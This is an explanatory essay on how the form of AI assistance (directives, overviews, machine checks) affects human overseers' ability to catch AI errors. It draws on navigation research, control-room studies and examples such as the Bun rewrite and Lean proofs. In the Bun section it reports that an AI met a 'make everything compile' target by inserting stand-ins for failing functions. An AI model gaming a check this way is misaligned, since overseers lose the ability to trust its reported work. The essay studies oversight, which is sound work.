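# How the form of AI assistance affects human supervisors' ability to catch AI errors

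## What an overseer must know to catch an AI's error

Human overseers of AI are people responsible for judging an AI system's outputs or actions and correcting them when they are wrong. A radiologist who reviews an AI's reading of a scan is an overseer, and so is an engineer who approves changes proposed by a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code on its own). Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, but such oversight fails easily. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists failures in which overseers miss wrong outputs, notice them but do not intervene effectively, or add errors of their own.

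How well an overseer catches an AI's errors may depend on the form of the AI's help. A directive tells a person what to do next, such as "turn left" or "approve this change". An overview shows how the parts of a situation are related and leaves the choice of action to the person.

### Errors as mismatches

Suppose a company is moving its customer records from an old database table to a new one, and a coding agent has written the plan. The first three steps create the new table, copy the records across, and switch the website over. Step 4 is "delete the old customer table". But the nightly billing job, which sends out invoices, still reads customers' addresses from the old table. If the engineer approves step 4, tonight's invoices will fail.

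The engineer cannot tell from the wording of step 4 that it is wrong. The step follows sensibly from step 3, and it would be correct in a company that had already moved its billing job. She can see the error only by comparing the step with the fact that her company has not moved the job. Overseers catch errors by noticing a mismatch between the AI's output and something they know independently, so an engineer who knows only what the agent has told her cannot catch this one.

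Gaube and colleagues describe this more formally, as signal detection. The overseer gathers cues, such as a discrepancy between the model's output and a valid external benchmark, until the evidence is strong enough to justify intervening. A cue must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the database case, someone must have recorded that the billing job reads the old table, and the engineer must look at that record and realise that the job cannot read a table that no longer exists.

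A careful reader can catch some errors without knowing anything about the company. If the plan had deleted the old table in step 1 and copied records out of it in step 2, the contradiction would have been visible in the plan itself. Many engineers will also stop at the word "delete" out of general caution, but they still need the fact about billing to judge whether the deletion is safe. Without it, an engineer can only block every deletion or let every deletion through.

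An overseer also needs more than knowledge. Following earlier work, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an effective overseer needs: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An engineer who sees the conflict but has no permission to halt the agent lacks causal power, so the invoices still fail. The form of the AI's output mainly affects epistemic access, or what the overseer is in a position to know.

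### What each form of output reveals

The engineer learns from the directive which action comes next and where it falls in the sequence. She can check that the deletion comes after the copying, but the directive doesn't show her what else depends on the table.

If the engineer instead gets an overview, she sees a diagram with a box for every program and every table, and an arrow wherever a program reads a table. One arrow runs from the old customer table to the billing job. The diagram contains no warning, but it does show her the fact she needs. She still has to connect the arrow to the proposed deletion herself, which takes time, and she may fail to do it.

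Some relevant facts may appear in neither the plan nor the diagram. A year-end tax report may read the same table from a server that nobody thought to draw, or the billing job may be due for retirement tomorrow, so the deletion could wait a day. The problem is worse if the agent also draws the diagram. If it missed the billing job when it searched the code, both the plan and the diagram may omit the job. The two would then agree, which would reassure the engineer without being evidence that the plan is safe. An overview is therefore not always independent knowledge. The engineer's protection here is her world model, her own understanding of how the parts of the situation fit together, which she can use without the AI. If she repaired the billing job last spring, she will notice that its arrow is missing from the diagram.

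Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has a standard vocabulary for this contrast. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a low or high degree, independently of the others. The dependency diagram automates the first two stages. A recommendation to delete the table automates the selection of a decision, even if a human presses the button, and an agent that runs the deletion itself also automates the final stage. The paper's premise is that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it, so choosing which stages to automate also means choosing what the person still has to think about.

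### Routes and maps

Psychologists who study how people find their way make a similar distinction, and much of the evidence on directives and overviews comes from their field. Route knowledge is memory of a sequence of landmarks and turns along one path, such as left at the petrol station, then right at the bakery. Survey knowledge is knowing where places are relative to one another. It does not depend on where the person is standing, and it lets them work out shortcuts, detours and new routes. The mental representation of this knowledge is called a cognitive map, a term that Edward Tolman made famous in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948).

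Tolman drew in part on a 1946 experiment in which he and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and offered a fan of new ones. Of 53 rats, 19 eventually chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. This does not prove that rats carry maps in their heads, although textbooks have long presented it as proof. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collected 47 experiments with this maze, on rats, monkeys and humans, and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of them. The term "cognitive map" is still a useful name for survey knowledge, as long as nobody relies on this maze alone as evidence that such maps exist.

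*Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task* (Kim and Bock, 2020) found that people learning a new place gained knowledge of its landmarks, its routes and its overall layout (survey knowledge) in parallel, starting with their first time through. Alexander Siegel and Sheldon White had proposed in 1975 that people learn these in stages, with landmarks first, then routes, and survey knowledge last. On their account, a newcomer who follows directions would have no mental map for some time, whatever form the directions took. In Kim and Bock's experiment, 60 young adults walked the same three routes through a virtual city ten times. One task after each round was to draw a line from one route's destination towards the others. Participants had never travelled between the destinations, because the experimenters returned them to a common starting point after every route,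 so they could not answer directly from a memory of turns alone.

Following a route therefore does not rule out learning the map, but the task was quite different from following a satnav. Participants were told which turns to take only in the first two rounds. In the other eight, they had to name each turn themselves, and the experimenter corrected their mistakes.

In the database case, knowing the order of the four steps is like route knowledge, and knowing which programs read which tables is like survey knowledge. This is only an analogy, since a software system has no compass directions and people may learn it differently from a town.

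### Why the knowledge fades

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic argument that automation undermines the knowledge its supervisors need. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate whatever they can specify and leave operators the odd and difficult cases. Operators therefore lose the routine work that had taught them how the plant behaves. She argued that people develop such knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and that they retrieve it well only if they retrieve it often. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

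Overseers also know less about what the system is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over suddenly lacks that feel. An engineer whose agent has handled two hundred routine migrations is in a similar position when the next one goes wrong, because she has not traced a dependency for months and does not know what the agent changed this morning.

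Bainbridge thought that watching for errors could be harder than taking over. The monitor of a complex process has to know what correct behaviour would look like, which takes special training or displays. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, it is also unclear what standard a person should use to reject its decisions.

Two of her remarks concern the form of assistance. She wrote that an operator who follows advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'", which counts against directives. But she also speculated, based on memory research, that an overview display people can absorb without thinking might not teach them much about the process, since people remember best what they have had to process for meaning.

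Her argument is about control rooms. The studies of its time supported it, but she ran no experiment to test it. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, applies the argument to present-day AI and calls the parallels clear, but acknowledges that researchers understand very little about how handing parts of a job to AI affects people's cognitive skills. Measurements are needed to establish how much skill people actually lose.

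### Counting the errors that people catch

Measuring oversight requires looking separately at the cases where the AI is wrong. The catch rate, P(person right | AI wrong), is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person still reaches the right one. A second measure, P(person right | AI right), is the share of the AI's correct answers on which the person is also correct. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) use both measures for groups of raters and point out that overall accuracy can rise while the catch rate falls.

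The arithmetic is simple. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

P(person right) = P(AI right) × P(person right | AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(person right | AI wrong)

In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed steps, the AI gets 80 right and 20 wrong. An engineer judges each step twice, once without seeing the AI's answers and once seeing them.

| | Without the AI's answers | With the AI's answers | Accepting every answer |
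|---|---|---|---|
| Right where the AI is right (of 80) | 60 | 68 | 80 |
| Right where the AI is wrong (of 20) | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Right overall (of 100) | 72 | 72 | 80 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Her average is unchanged, but she now catches only a third as many errors as before. In the last column, someone who accepts everything has the best overall score but catches no errors. This is an extreme case of overreliance, which means accepting wrong output that a person could have rejected.

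As an AI gets better, an overseer's average accuracy reveals less about how often they catch its errors. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in the overseer's accuracy on its correct answers offsets a loss of four points in the catch rate, so the average stays the same. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same gain offsets a loss of nineteen points. These numbers are hypothetical, but Shi and colleagues did find lower catch rates with both kinds of AI assistance they tried.

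A high catch rate proves little by itself either. An engineer who rejects every step will stop every bad deletion, but also every good one, so the catch rate has to be reported with its companion figure. Studies also define a caught error differently. *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI judge of teaching videos, counted an error as caught when an expert disagreed with the AI's output, and its experts often recognised a faulty output without changing their own rating. Under the definition above, an error is caught only if the person ends up with the right answer.

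### Three outcomes that come apart

Studies of assistance measure three outcomes, and a result on one does not automatically apply to the others. The first is performance with the aid, which is how well people do while they have help. An engineer using an AI agent, for example, may finish forty migrations in the time that ten used to take. The second is knowledge retained, which is what she can do after the help is gone. Measuring it takes an unaided test, such as switching the agent off and asking her which programs read the customer table. The third is the catch rate. To measure it, a researcher must look at steps where the agent was wrong, planting errors if necessary, and count how often the engineer ends up with the right decision.

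She could do very well on the migrations and be unable to name any program that reads the table. She could also know that billing uses it and still approve step 4 at the end of a long day. Conversely, an engineer who knows little about the system may stop the deletion because a second program flagged it. A study that finds satnav users draw poor maps of a town has measured retained knowledge, and linking the poor maps to missed errors requires a further argument.

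There are three main views about what form AI assistance should take. Some people favour overviews because they think that seeing how the parts fit together helps people build a world model, which they can later use to spot a bad instruction. Others favour directives, which demand less of people, and doubt that the knowledge lost is worth the effort of keeping it. A third group hopes to rely on assisted checking, meaning AI help with testing an answer, such as a critique or a debate. The three groups disagree about whether people who follow directives learn less, whether people who know more catch more wrong instructions, and whether help with checking can make up for knowledge the overseer lacks.

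## The case for overviews

People who favour overviews want users to reason with the help of AI but reach the conclusion themselves. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) calls AI tools used this way "pre-conclusive".

The fullest argument for this view comes from research on navigation. In *Wayfinding Through Orientation*, Schwering, Krukar and colleagues (2017) object that turn-by-turn systems reduce the traveller's task to following one instruction after another. They want directions that keep travellers aware of where they are in relation to the places around them. They argue that people need this awareness to verify instructions and to fit new facts about a place into what they already know.

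They compare two shoppers who walk to the same shop by the same familiar route. One knows the surrounding district and the other knows only the route. Both may arrive at the same time, but only the first realises on the way that she is close to her favourite sandwich place. Timing the walks would not reveal this difference. Similarly, two engineers who approve a hundred sound migrations would look alike, and only a migration with a bad step would show which of them knew the system.

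### What an overview contains

In one study, Schwering and colleagues gave people written directions for a 3.9-kilometre route through a German city, with the street names changed. Two of the versions read roughly as follows.

| Version | Sample directions |
|---|---|
| Turn by turn | Turn left onto Empire Street and drive for 350 m. Take Hudson Street for 650 m, then Main Street for 140 m. |
| Orientation | Follow the street that leads away from the city centre. Cross the inner ring road, which circles the city. Just after a big church on your right, you will come to a junction. |

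A driver can check the turn-by-turn version against street signs and the distance counter. The orientation version gives her more to compare with what she sees. If she is supposed to be leaving the centre but its cathedral keeps getting closer, something is wrong, even if she has followed every turn correctly.

Orientation information includes landmarks at turns, landmarks along the route between turns, and what Schwering and colleagues call global landmarks, such as the city centre, which help even when they are far from the route. A turn instruction needs at most a landmark at the turn. But when the researchers asked 21 people to describe, in speech or writing, routes through an area they knew, only 19% of the landmarks mentioned were at turns. Another 61% were elsewhere along the route, and 20% were global. All 21 participants mentioned global landmarks unprompted. So orientation information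 is a normal part of human directions, though people may include details out of habit that do not help the listener.

No one in the paper's three studies was given a wrong instruction, so the claim that oriented people can verify directions is supported only by argument. The studies measured what people learned about the layout, but overall differences in pointing accuracy were not statistically significant.

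A navigation system would also have to produce orientation information automatically, for any route. Löwen and Schwering (2019), in *An algorithm for the selection of route dependent orientation information*, wrote a program that does this. It collects features near the route from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, and gives each one a score:

score = B × (w₁C + w₂R + w₃U + w₄D + w₅O)

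- B is 1 if the feature lies within a set distance of the traveller and 0 if it does not. The distance depends on whether the map is meant to show one junction or a whole city.
- C is a weight for the type of feature. The researchers chose these by hand, with 0.8 for a historic site, 0.3 for a shop and 0.1 for a bus stop.
- R is 1 for a feature at a junction or turn and 0.5 for one elsewhere along the route.
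- U is 1 divided by the number of features of the same type in range, because one shop among four is harder to identify than the only one.
- D falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the feature gets further from the route.
- O is 1 for a feature ahead of the traveller, 0.5 for one to the side and 0.1 for one behind.

The five w's set how much each factor counts, and they add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.2, a historic church right beside the route, at a junction ahead, scores 0.2 × (0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.96 if it is the only historic site in range. One of four shops on a stretch of road the traveller has already passed scores 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.43, so the program would highlight the church first.

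Unlike landmarks in a town, the energy flowing through a power plant's pipes is invisible to the operator. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, two engineers who studied how people control such plants, note in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* that people cannot directly observe the properties of a complex technical system that matter for its goals. The display therefore has to make them visible. Their method for designing such displays, *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), is called ecological because it starts from the system that people have to control rather than a list of their tasks.

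The designer first describes the system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Rasmussen called this an abstraction hierarchy. For a small hypothetical plant that supplies hot water, it might look like this:

| Level | In the hot-water plant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Deliver 6 litres a minute at 60°C |
| Balances and laws | Water flowing in equals water flowing out plus any change in the tank; the same holds for heat |
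| General functions | Pumping, storing, heating |
| Components | Pump running, valve half open, heater at 80% |
| Physical form | Where each part is and what condition it is in |

Reading down the table shows how the plant achieves its purpose, and reading up shows why each part is there. A conventional control panel mostly shows the components, while an ecological display also shows the higher levels and the constraints that connect them.

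Those constraints should help most with faults that nobody foresaw. An alarm or a written procedure covers only the problems its designer thought of, but the water balance holds whatever has gone wrong. If 10 litres a minute flow into the tank and 6 flow out, the tank should gain 4 litres a minute. If the display shows it gaining only 1, the operator can tell that 3 litres a minute are escaping or one of the gauges is wrong, even if no designer imagined a crack in that tank. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2015), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, describe helping operators with unanticipated events as one of the original purposes of the approach. However, the theory came before the evidence. An early thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, found no previous experiment comparing such a multilevel display with any other kind, and set out to run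 one on how people handle unfamiliar events.

The arrow to the billing job in the engineer's dependency diagram is a constraint of the same kind. It is a reason not to take any step that removes the customer table, even one nobody foresaw.

Ecological design and orientation-based navigation differ over how hard people should have to think. Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish skilled routine, following rules, and reasoning from knowledge, and they want a display to support all three without forcing people to reason harder than the task requires. Schwering and colleagues want travellers to learn the town. These goals can conflict if Bainbridge is right in guessing that people remember little of a display they absorb without thinking. An operator may catch a leak by reading it straight off a good display, yet learn nothing more about the plant and still depend on the display next time.

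### Help before the decision

An AI that gives an overview of the situation can be useful before there is anything to decide. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) designed one for airline pilots, who sometimes have to divert to another airport because of an engine failure or a sick passenger. Most AI aids for such decisions recommend an option, and the pilot reasons backward from it, looking for grounds to accept or reject it. The researchers wanted pilots to reason forward instead, from the facts to a choice.

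In the forward version, a tablet shows the pilot a map of the surrounding airports and a table of their runways, weather, distance in minutes and the fuel left on arrival. The tablet is on throughout the flight, and the system keeps checking every airport and marks possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. If an emergency happens, the pilot selects its type and the markings change. For example, a 16-knot crosswind might be unremarkable in normal flight but turn yellow or red after an engine failure. The system never recommends an airport. In the recommendation version, the pilot uses the tablet only after an emergency happens, when it ranks the airports and suggests up to three.

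Before anything goes wrong, a pilot flying from Tenerife to Munich can use the forward version to note that Casablanca is currently the best place for an urgent landing. If a passenger then has a heart attack, the pilot has a plan to check against the updated table. Some of the 32 professional pilots who tried the system in a simulator prepared this way.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) applies the same idea at the moment of decision. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what the right answer is, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller argues that most AI decision aids resemble Bluster, even when they explain their answers, because the explanation only supports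 the answer the machine has already given. He calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

His example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. A doctor sees seven possible diagnoses, with the three most likely in bold. When she selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the evidence for it: the lesion is on the back, has a certain colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds. It also lists the evidence against it: the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour. She can do the same for melanoma before deciding for herself. The screen gives an overview of a single case by showing how each finding supports or counts against each diagnosis.

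Miller bases the design on research into how experts make decisions. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that presents evidence only for its own answer gives them little help in finding evidence against it.

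He also acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach probably demands more mental effort. He therefore recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person has time to explore. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) turned the idea into a working tool for skin images. But when *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested the approach, participants engaged only superficially with the evidence and did not make better decisions.

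### When the AI draws the map

All these designs depend on the overview being right, and increasingly an AI will draw it. If the coding agent draws the engineer's diagram and repeats its mistake there, studying the diagram carefully will only make her more confident that the deletion is safe.

A separate tool's diagram can be far more useful for catching an agent's errors than one drawn from the agent's own search, even if it is no more accurate. Suppose the agent misses a crucial dependency in 10 out of 100 migrations and proposes a dangerous step each time. A diagram drawn from the same search would lack the crucial arrow in all ten cases. If the separate tool also misses one dependency in ten, but its misses are unrelated to the agent's, its diagram would show the arrow in about nine of those ten cases.

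Omissions are harder to notice than false entries. An arrow that should not be there may conflict with something the engineer knows, but when an arrow is missing, she has nothing to check. Omissions can also have trivial causes. Löwen and Schwering generated three maps for one route, and their program highlighted a residential area on two of them but did not select it for the third. The area got a low score for uniqueness because OpenStreetMap had stored it as many small pieces, a reason that a traveller could not have guessed from the map.

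An overview can also mislead by what it emphasises. The pilots' table had no column for air traffic, and Zhang and colleagues had told them that the AI considered nothing outside the table. In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and nearby Hanover, the obvious alternative, was filling up with other diverted planes. Four of the eight pilots who had the coloured hints but no recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic. Only one of the eight with a plain table, which also left out traffic, did so. With groups this small the difference could be chance, but the pilots' comments suggest that the colours contributed. The system had marked slightly wet runways at other airports in red, and some pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they judged the runways safe.

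One reply from defenders of overviews is to link every item to the raw evidence, so that clicking on an arrow in the engineer's diagram opens the line of code that reads the table. The pilots' tablet had a version of this, a box with the original weather reports and official notices for whichever airport they selected. Links make false entries easy to expose, though checking each one takes some time. They help much less with omissions, because a missing arrow has no link. To find it, the engineer would have to search the code herself, which the diagram was meant to spare her.

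Another reply is to take the map from a separate source. Many databases can log which programs read each table, and this log does not depend on the agent's reading of the code. It would reveal the billing job after one night, but would need to cover a full year to reveal a tax report that runs every December. The company has to pay for the second source and maintain it, and when the log and the agent's map differ, someone has to find out which is right.

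The separate source could also be another AI. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining evidence from several AI agents with different expertise. In its medical example, the doctor sees a graph in which symptoms support or count against diagnoses, and diagnoses support or count against treatments. Each item has a weight. A doctor who distrusts a test result can correct the graph by lowering the result's weight or adding her own evidence, and the system then recalculates how strong the case for each treatment is. But the graph ends in a ranked list of treatments, which has some of the same influence as a recommendation, and the position paper reports no trial. Several agents may also share mistakes if they run on the same model or read the same outdated documents.

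The third option is for people to create the overview themselves. In November, Storey (2026) presented a tool for this in *Cognitive Tours*. She is concerned about what she calls cognitive debt, which builds up when AI helps a team write software faster than its members can understand it. Eventually, nobody can confidently explain how the system works or what a change would do.

In Cognitive Tours, developers see a graph in their web browser. Each point, or waypoint, stands for something worth understanding, such as a user's need, a design decision, a piece of code, a test or an unanswered question. Labelled lines show how the waypoints are connected, such as a feature that "addresses" a need. Developers choose the waypoints, place them by hand and write the descriptions. They can then arrange some waypoints into a tour, a guided path with commentary for colleagues. The engineer in the database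 case might add the billing job and draw a line labelled "reads" to the customer table. To draw that line, she would have to find out what the job reads, which would give her the fact she needs to reject the deletion.

The AI audits the graph by comparing it with the code and the record of recent changes, and reports descriptions that no longer match or new work that nobody has recorded. It can suggest a waypoint and fill in basic facts such as the file's location, but it asks the developer what she decided, why, and what else she considered. It never writes to the map, and it drafts explanations only on request, after prompting the developer to write her own. Other tools divide the work differently. In Storey's comparison, people write everything in CodeTour, while DeepWiki and Google's Code Wiki generate documentation for a whole codebase without a human author.

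Storey's experience shows both the value of the audit and the weakness of a map made by hand. In one evening of AI-assisted work, she made more than 20 changes to the tool and recorded none of them on its map. When she ran the audit the next day, the first item it listed was a decision to give each student team a separate site and database. This contradicted a design record still shown as current on the map, so a new colleague relying on the map would have believed the opposite of what the code did. Storey took some days to write the correction. She found the work tedious even with the AI's help, but it helped her pick up the project again weeks later.

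Writing things down first is a burden in other settings too. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes an investment tool that asks people to write their own plan before the AI comments on it. Some participants found the writing helped them think, but it could also be difficult and tiring. Participants split evenly between this tool and one that just recommended investments.

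A map made by hand is independent of the AI's mistakes but contains the author's own, and the AI that audits it may overlook the billing job just as the coding agent did. Storey has not yet tested whether people gain a better understanding from writing tours than from reading AI-generated ones. If the benefit does come from the writing, it goes mainly to the engineer who writes the tour. Colleagues who only follow her tour will miss whatever she left out.

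## The case for directives

Storey found it tedious to keep her map of the code up to date, even with an AI auditing it. People who favour directives think most overseers should not try to maintain one. A satnav's "turn left" takes a second to read and requires no knowledge of the town, and a good satnav is nearly always right. If a coding agent makes a mistake in 2 of every 100 migrations, an engineer who studies a dependency diagram for ten minutes each time will spend almost 17 hours to catch at most two errors, and she may well have better uses for that time.

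Partial knowledge can also do harm. In the earlier example of 100 proposed steps, the engineer would have got more right by accepting all of them, because she misjudged 12 good steps and caught only 4 bad ones.

### When knowledge is worth its price

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, such as writing down a phone number instead of memorising it. It is often sensible. Few people, for example, would learn the layout of a town they will drive through once. Whether offloading is worthwhile depends on how often the outside source is wrong, how much harm an error does, and how much effort it takes to learn the subject and stay current.

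For an overseer, keeping a world model is worthwhile if

N × e × (c₁ − c₀) × L > K

- N is the number of tasks she oversees in a year.
- e is the share of those tasks in which the AI makes an error.
- c₁ is her catch rate with a world model, and c₀ is her catch rate without one.
- L is the cost of an error that she misses.
- K is the yearly cost of keeping the world model.

The left side is the loss her knowledge prevents each year. Suppose she oversees 500 migrations, and she catches 60% of errors if she knows the system and 20% if she does not. A missed error takes 20 hours to repair, and she needs 100 hours a year to keep up with the system. The two sides are equal when e = 100 / (500 × 0.4 × 20) = 2.5%.

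| AI's error rate | Errors a year | Extra errors caught | Repair hours saved | Hours spent learning | Net hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 2 | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| 2.5% | 12.5 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 25 | 10 | 200 | 100 | +100 |

With an error rate below 2.5%, she would do better to follow the agent's directives and repair the occasional damage. But these numbers are invented, and changing them can move the break-even rate a lot. If a missed error destroyed customer records and took 400 hours to repair, the break-even rate would fall to 0.125%, or one migration in 800. If the system changed so fast that keeping up with it took 300 hours a year, the break-even rate in the original example would rise to 7.5%.

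The comparison favours directives more as AI improves, provided the stakes stay the same. If a company gives a better agent riskier work, so that e halves and L doubles, the overseer's knowledge is worth as much as before.

She also has to know the error rate, which is hard for someone who misses most errors. Suppose the true rate is 5% and she has already let her knowledge lapse. She notices 5 of the year's 25 errors. If nobody traces the harm from the other 20 back to the agent, she will estimate its error rate at 1% and conclude that she was right to stop learning. Obvious failures, such as a night without invoices, would correct her estimate, but slow or hidden ones would not.

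The formula also assumes that the engineer can give up her knowledge and regain it at will. If Bainbridge is right that people develop such knowledge only through use, she cannot regain it in the week the agent becomes unreliable.

### How people use GPS

Drivers make a similar choice when they decide whether to use satnav. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 249 people, mostly students, in two preregistered studies. Participants reported how much they depended on GPS and how often they used it for turn-by-turn directions, looking over a route before leaving, estimating time and traffic, and finding places such as petrol stations on the way.

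In the second study, 61 of them also followed guided routes through a virtual campus and learned the positions of eight buildings. They then pointed from each building towards the others and placed all eight on a blank map. Those who reported more dependence on GPS did worse (r = −0.34), though dependence accounted for only about 12% of the variation in scores. The correlation between scores and use of turn-by-turn directions was weaker (−0.23) and not statistically significant. So the study links poor learning of a layout more clearly to feeling dependent on GPS than to following directives.

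It also cannot show which causes which. As Topete and colleagues point out, relying on GPS may weaken people's navigation, or poor navigators may rely on GPS because they need it, or both may be true.

Other results suggest that people offload selectively. They reported using every GPS function less in places they knew better, whether their sense of direction was good or poor. They most often used GPS for time and traffic estimates, which even a perfect mental map could not provide. Topete and colleagues conclude that people often use GPS to add to their knowledge of a place rather than replace it.

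These are people's own accounts of their habits, and nobody in the study received a wrong direction. Still, the accounts fit the cost-benefit argument, since people seem to use less help where they already have the knowledge. It is less clear that overseers of AI would do the same. A driver learns the way to work by driving it many times, but an engineer whose agent handles every migration may never become familiar with the system.

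### Letting a machine catch the errors

The argument so far is that directives are often worth using even though overseers who know less will miss more errors. A stronger version is that safety need not depend on the overseer's understanding at all, because something else can check the AI's work.

Mathematics has the strictest checks of this kind. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the stated definitions, axioms and earlier theorems.

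In November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most three edges. Kalai explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that the conjecture was that, for every polytope, this maximum stays below some polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of flat sides. A polynomial is an expression such as n³, which eventually grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

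The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. The stronger case for directives recommends trusting a conclusion in this way, without following the argument.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the Lean Language Reference, describes several levels of checking. In everyday use, two blue check marks beside a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks appear even if the proof relies on an unfinished earlier result, so a further command lists every assumption the theorem rests on.

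The strictest level is for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, and the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these. Working in a trusted environment, a person first writes the statement to be proved. A tool called Comparator then builds the AI's proof in isolation, rechecks it, and confirms that it proves that exact statement. Lean itself can still have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that made Lean appear to accept a bogus proof.

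If these layers work, the formal statement is true even if the overseer doesn't understand the proof, so people have far less to read. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation into Lean for an earlier set of AI-generated results required reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

When Lean verifies a formal proof, it does not verify the version written in ordinary language. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch does not make the theorem false, but readers of the written proof cannot assume that Lean has checked its reasoning.

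Although most software comes without a proof, much of it has tests. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes how he had AI translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original was 535,496 lines long. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once, and they finished in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

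The change added more than a million lines, too many for Sumner to read closely in that time, so he relied heavily on Bun's existing tests. The roughly 60,000 tests on Linux made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between what the program did and what it should do. He accepted the new version only after every test passed on every platform and he confirmed that none were being skipped.

A passed test shows only that the program behaved correctly in the case tested. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a placeholder number the AI had left in, which cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently no test stored enough filenames to exceed the new limit, though some real projects did.

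A proof about a program can cover every input, which tests cannot. De Moura reports in *Lean* (2026) that an AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The AI then proved that compressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte and decompressing it gives back the original.

### Choosing what to check

A program that "compressed" files by leaving them unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. Someone has to notice that the theorem doesn't cover size and add a test for it. The theorem also covers only the zlib code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer ran a large number of test inputs through this version and found a memory bug in the software that runs Lean programs.

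A slip in a definition can make a valid proof worthless. If someone stating the Hirsch problem in Lean mistakenly asked for the longest route between two corners that visits no corner twice, instead of the shortest route, ordinary cubes would "disprove" the conjecture. A 20-dimensional cube has 40 flat sides, and its opposite corners are 20 edges apart, but a route through all its corners has 1,048,575 edges, and that number roughly doubles with each extra dimension. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who knows what the conjecture is about would see the problem.

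Even a correct statement may matter less than it seems to. Companies solve planning problems with the simplex method, which theorists traditionally describe as moving from corner to corner of a polytope. A manager might take the Hirsch disproof to mean that this method is too slow to rely on, and the Lean certificate contains nothing to correct that impression. Huiberts explains that practical versions of the method do not work the way theorists describe. She adds that, according to an AI, the smallest polytope in the construction has so many dimensions that writing out the number would take 10¹⁹ zeros.

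Sumner supplied much of the equivalent knowledge for Bun. He had written its first version, and he read a lot of the new code alongside the old. When he asked for all the code to compile, the AI met that target by putting stand-ins in place of the functions that would not compile, instead of fixing them. He then told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. Bun is good evidence that tests let one expert supervise far more work than he could read. It is unknown whether someone new to the code could have done the same.

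People who favour directives can accept all this. Knowing which checks matter requires much less knowledge than understanding the whole system, and one expert can write the checks for many overseers. Bun's tests are also a form of offloading, since they store what its engineers knew about how Bun should behave.

### Where such checks exist

Machine checks work best when people can say in advance what a right answer looks like and a machine can test for it cheaply.

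| Task | What a machine can check beforehand | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement means what people intend |
| Translating a program | Whether the new version passes the old tests | Whether the tests cover what users rely on |
| Deleting a database table | Whether anything fails in a trial without it | Whether the trial included every program that matters |
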